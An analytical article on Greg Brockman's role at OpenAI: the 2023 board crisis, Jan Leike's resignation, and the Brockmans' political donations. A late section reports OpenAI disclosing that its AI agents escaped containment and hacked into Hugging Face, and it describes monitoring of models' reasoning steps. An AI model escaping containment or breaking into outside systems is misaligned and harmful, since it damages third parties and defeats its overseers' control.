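In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Brockman (the chairman), Altman, Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. According to Fortune (2023), they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that Brockman would stay at the company. They gave no separate reason for removing Brockman.

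Brockman resigned the same day. The next morning, he and Altman planned a backup company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house, according to the summary of Brockman's later interview on the podcast The Knowledge Project. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported that by Monday the two had agreed to join Microsoft. More than 500 employees had signed a letter demanding that both return, according to Fortune (2023), and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman and Brockman were back at OpenAI within days. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, but Brockman, who had been chairman, returned as president without a board seat.

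In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and a separate memo critical of Brockman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Musk's lawyers did not have the second memo at the time of the deposition. At the 2026 trial, one of them, Steven Molo, said that a Sutskever memo criticised Brockman as a manager and that the board removed him shortly afterwards, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. This is a lawyer's description, and it does not show how much the memo influenced the other directors.

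Sutskever also mentioned Brockman in the memo about Altman. He wrote that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. Sutskever testified that he thought the terms unfair. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired from Stripe", which he said he had heard from Murati and never checked with Brockman. But Brockman told Stratechery that he had decided to leave, and that Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Altman for advice, hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. An unchecked second-hand remark deserves little weight against Brockman's own account. Sutskever said that the board's process was "rushed", and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

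The board said it dismissed Altman over his candour, and former directors questioned his honesty and integrity at the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, so his doubts dated from around the launch of ChatGPT or earlier. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the affair, blamed a breakdown of trust and found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Many people at the time thought the crisis was a fight between safety and speed. On 20 November Fortune contrasted OpenAI's promise of safe AGI with the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT, and Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman (Fortune (2023)).

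The complaints about candour also involved safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). A director could therefore have dismissed Altman out of concern for safety without wanting OpenAI to slow down, because a board cannot oversee safety if its chief executive misleads people about it.

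In the Stratechery interview, Brockman blamed "interpersonal tensions that had built up", which he said the company had failed to deal with soon enough. He saw no direct link to ChatGPT's success, though he said everyone felt the stakes rising as the technology advanced. His account fits the testimony better than a simple fight over speed does, but it is milder than what the witnesses described. "Tensions" suggests fault on all sides, whereas Sutskever and Murati accused Altman of deception. The board also removed Brockman, so he has a reason to prefer the milder version.

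### Leike's resignation and the joint reply

The dispute over safety became more explicit in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned. He and Sutskever, who left the same week, had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In posts on X on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He thought it should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

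Altman and Brockman replied the next day in a message they both signed and Brockman posted. They answered the charge that OpenAI was not taking AGI seriously enough by saying that it had raised awareness of the risks, called for international governance before this was popular, and helped develop ways to test models for catastrophic risks. They answered the charge about products by saying that OpenAI's teams had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and had kept improving the model's behaviour and their monitoring of abuse. They agreed that preparing for future models would get harder. They cited the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's 2023 procedure for assessing severe risks before release, and said that systems able to act on a user's behalf would need a great deal of new safety research.

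In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman and Sam Altman wrote that they did not know when such systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They promised rigorous testing and "world-class security". They also repeated the argument for gradual release, saying that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, so experience with real systems should guide the work.

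Altman and Brockman's reply did not address Leike's most specific complaint, which was about computing power. They could have answered with a figure, since OpenAI had promised the superalignment team in July 2023 a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Most of the work they listed was real, but Leike had said that OpenAI did too little safety work compared with its work on products, and a list of achievements could not show whether he was right. Their willingness to delay releases was closer to an answer, although they did not say what would require a delay.

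### The leave of absence

On 5 August 2024 Brockman announced on X that he would take a sabbatical until the end of the year. He wrote that it was his first chance to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier, and that the company still had a safe AGI to build. He did not mention the board crisis or any disagreement over safety. When Stratechery asked him two years later whether the leave was connected to the events of November 2023, he talked about the tensions of 2023 but did not say whether they had led to it. It is also unclear whether the complaints about his management played a part.

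During Brockman's leave, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in an August 2024 letter that the federal government should set such rules rather than states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Brockman is not known to have taken a public position on it. His April 2023 post calling for compulsory testing overlapped somewhat with the bill, but he had not said whether states should impose such testing.

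He returned in November, about seven weeks earlier than planned, and called the break the longest vacation of his life. Bloomberg reported that he had told staff he was working with Altman on a new role for himself, focused on major technical challenges.

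## Political money and its critics, 2025 and after

OpenAI argued against SB 1047, saying that the federal government, not the states, should make such rules. A year later, Brockman and his wife, Anna, supplied half of the first $50 million given to a political group that made a similar argument.

### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It launched in August 2025, aimed at the 2026 congressional elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that the $100 million network would support friendly Democrats and Republicans in state and national races and oppose politicians it saw as holding the AI industry back. Its main backers were the Brockmans and Andreessen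 Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also supported it.

Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a crypto-sceptic senator from Ohio, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Such a group can influence politicians it never campaigns against, because they have seen what happened to others. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* called Fairshake "a guillotine hanging over the heads of lawmakers". Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman.

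Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, a site that tracks technology money in politics, objects that this structure obscures where the funds came from.

At its launch the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. It also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). It says it wants a national framework, and Build American AI has run advertisements asking Congress to replace separate state rules with a single standard, which is known as federal pre-emption.

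A company can reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but if Congress pre-empts state laws and puts little in their place, developers will have fewer duties than before. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. It passed the House and failed in the Senate. Critics therefore have some reason to doubt that the industry, which supports a national framework, would support a strict one.

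### What the Brockmans gave

Leading the Future reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists gifts of $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman on 12 September 2025. Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million three weeks earlier. The only other contribution that year was $100,000 from Perplexity.

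The Brockmans had promised $50 million in all, according to Leading the Future, which told The New York Times in February 2026 that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not arrive by then or in the following quarter. FEC data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) show that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz had doubled their contribution to $50 million by 31 March, while the Brockmans' total had not changed.

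The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, in September 2025, or $12.5 million each according to The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*. Lake (2026), in *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home*, wrote that each of them gave $25 million, citing the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. But the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) says the two gave $25 million "together". A $25 million total also fits the filing that Schouten (2026) described for CNN in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. She calculated that $25 million was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between July and late December. A $50 million total would have been nearly half.

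The best-supported total for the couple is therefore $50 million, split equally between the two groups. Lake also counted $50 million as already paid to Leading the Future, which the FEC data contradict. Even the lower total far exceeds Brockman's earlier federal contributions. NOTUS found that the largest of these was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

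Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future set out to defeat him. It gave Think Big $5 million in December 2025, and Think Big spent about $2 million opposing Bores early in the campaign. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a group on the other side of the AI debate, spent nearly $470,000 supporting him, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

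A single race is weak evidence of how much such spending achieves. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Leading the Future had just sent another $20 million to its two affiliates and still had $31.5 million.

Brockman's money helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which is milder than the reporting and testing rules he had called for in April 2023 but has a similar purpose. He could answer that he wanted national rules, or that a donor does not pick a super PAC's targets. In a May 2026 interview, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Stan.

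### Brockman's defence

Brockman explained his giving on X on New Year's Eve 2025, writing that he and his wife had become politically active to support "policies that advance American innovation" and to encourage officials and technology companies to work together. He praised the Trump administration's "growth-focused mindset", Schouten reported. He believed the United States had to work closely with researchers and entrepreneurs to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. He also wrote on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation. It means being thoughtful."

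That last statement is consistent with what he told Congress in 2018 and with the 2023 proposals, which exempted weaker models. In it, he did not name a rule he would accept. Earlier that December, by contrast, the president he praised had issued an executive order intended to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

In February 2026 he told WIRED that another reason for his donations was that public opinion was turning against AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* (2026), a hostile account of the interview, reported that he saw himself as an apolitical founder and called AI "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created". He said that making it benefit everyone was "the most important thing". When WIRED asked about the killing of two people by federal agents in Minnesota that January, he replied that AI was "a uniting technology".

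Gizmodo cited a Pew poll from September 2025 in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. If Brockman thinks those people are mistaken, paying for advertisements that make the case for AI is an ordinary response. Helping to defeat candidates who share the public's concern is harder to defend that way, because it doesn't answer the concern and makes laws addressing it less likely. The gift to MAGA Inc. is even harder to describe as apolitical, since that group exists to support one politician.

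### Objections inside OpenAI

The Journal reported that some OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. OpenAI responded on 1 June 2026 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", it wrote, adding that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent.

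The separation is clear legally but less so politically, because Brockman is the company's president and much of his fortune depends on it. OpenAI had also taken the same side as the group's other main funder over the 2025 moratorium. By 2026, though, the company was pursuing a different route. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer on persuading large states to copy one another's laws and so "de facto create a national standard".

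About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. He said he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not say he had changed his mind about the group's aims, so the message is better evidence that he was under pressure than that his views had changed. He did not announce the decision publicly, and the public learned of it from The New York Times on 30 September.

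In July, some OpenAI employees promised a total of more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigners had set up to counter Leading the Future. The Alliance later credited Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and his Slack message partly supports that claim. Charlie Blaettler of the Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is", while funding a super PAC whose "sole purpose" was to oppose candidates who favour regulation.

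Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, replied that the group sought members of Congress who would "advance a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". If Hunt means this, Blaettler's "sole purpose" is an overstatement, since the group does ask Congress for a law. But Hunt did not say what a strong framework would require of a developer or address the Brockmans' donation.

AI companies and their executives are funding both sides of the argument over federal pre-emption of state AI rules. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes pre-emption, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called pre-emption "too blunt".

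### Safety and regulation after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a roundtable that week, Brockman suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do, according to *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In 2018 he had asked government to start by measuring AI progress, which he now conceded was difficult even for developers.

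Brockman was more specific about regulation in his interview with Shontell (2026), *What it’s like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, than he had been in his posts on X. She asked about a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI overseer resembling FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brockman called the idea "quite good". He argued that a regulatory vacuum "slows everyone down", because companies cannot make good decisions when they do not know the rules or whom to ask. He said more voices would help, provided it was clear who made the decisions.

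This argument for oversight also appeals to people who want AI to advance quickly. In 2023 Brockman, Altman and Sutskever made a broader argument, based on the risk to human survival, for an international authority. A body like FINRA could be strict or lenient depending on who wrote its rules, and he did not say what powers it should have.

He also told Shontell that people underrate OpenAI's "extreme focus on AI safety", citing its treatment of reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff can read the steps for signs of misbehaviour. He said that training a model to make the steps look good would improve its performance, but the steps would no longer faithfully show how it reached its answer. OpenAI had decided never to do this. If the company keeps to that rule, it is giving up some performance for safety, which is better evidence of commitment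 than a list of safety projects. However, outsiders cannot verify much of this because the training happens inside the company.

In August, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements as a result. The post was mostly practical advice to other companies. He urged them to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers found them. He tried this on his personal website, where ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them.

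The admission weakens OpenAI's case for judging its own models. Its approach to safety depends on those judgements, including under the Preparedness Framework that Brockman and Altman had cited in reply to Jan Leike. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* noted that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. The underestimate came before this reorganisation, and the order of events does not prove that the reorganisation weakened anything.

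In the same post, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had released its models' hacking abilities only to "trusted defenders", while other companies had published open-weight models that were only a few months behind. He expected the next open-weight model to make attacks considerably worse. But when Shontell asked whether the United States should restrict Chinese open models, he said OpenAI had started from the view that "there should be more AI in the world", and that start-ups had to be able to flourish. He did not call for a ban. By 2026 he was defending wide access to AI, with its most dangerous abilities reserved for vetted users, and was no longer arguing that OpenAI should publish how its leading models work.

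Brockman and five other technology executives later signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on behalf of their companies. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The 2023 proposal also included outside audits, but it would have let an authority require them. Companies can leave the voluntary agreement, and it does not bind those that never signed.

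Rozen reported on that signature alongside the political spending for Reuters on 21 October. Leading the Future was by then spending millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races. It supported Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who favours pre-emption, and two candidates who say they oppose "heavy-handed" AI regulation. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on the donations. Someone could consistently support both the agreement and the group by believing that companies should accept outside checks and that the law should leave them mostly free. That position falls well short of the compulsory testing Brockman called for in 2023.

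### Explanations of the decade

Julian Scoffield of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, believes that Brockman and other Silicon Valley donors set out to "purchase influence over tech policy". Scoffield points to Brockman's visits to the White House, including one in September 2025 when he thanked Trump for how the administration "has really embraced AI". This account fits poorly with the dates, because Brockman was already a guest in January 2025, when Trump unveiled OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, eight months before the donations. Scoffield also counts $50 million as paid to Leading the Future.

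Brockman's own words are better evidence for personal gain. He asked in his 2017 journal what would take him to $1 billion, and later testified that becoming a billionaire "definitely mattered". The couple made $50 million in political gifts, and his stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, so a 0.2 per cent rise in the company's value would more than repay them. The gifts therefore made financial sense, but this does not establish that money was the reason for them.

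Other writers have put more weight on OpenAI's need for capital. Sharon Goldman's profile of Brockman in Fortune (2025) described him as the executive in charge of about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments, at a company with revenue of about $13 billion a year. No plausible group of donors could have paid for those commitments. Brockman gave a similar explanation for OpenAI's first commercial service, telling Shontell that a research company had "needed to build a commercial product to sustain funding". The need for money explains why OpenAI became a company and stopped giving away models it could sell, but it explains much less about why its president would take sides in a congressional primary.

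In her 2020 article, Karen Hao blamed both competition and funding for the loss of OpenAI's early transparency. Later events have strengthened her argument about competition, which can explain both OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 in 2023 and its return to open weights in 2025. A simple desire for profit explains the return to open weights less well. OpenAI shares responsibility for the race among AI companies, since ChatGPT did a great deal to start it.

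Brockman says that only the means have changed. He told Stratechery that no existing corporate structure "fully encapsulates the mission", and that OpenAI had "innovated so much on corporate structure" around a mission that is "invariant". His interviewer, Ben Thompson, replied, "Innovate is one way to put it." The best evidence for Brockman's view is the 2015 announcement, in which OpenAI spoke of distributing AI as broadly as possible. ChatGPT now has nearly a billion users, far more than would ever have read OpenAI's papers or run its code.

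An aim as general as "more AI in the world" would fit almost any structure OpenAI might have chosen, including an ordinary company from the start. Brockman also did not always treat the structure as a detail. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI's moral standing depended on trying to remain a nonprofit.
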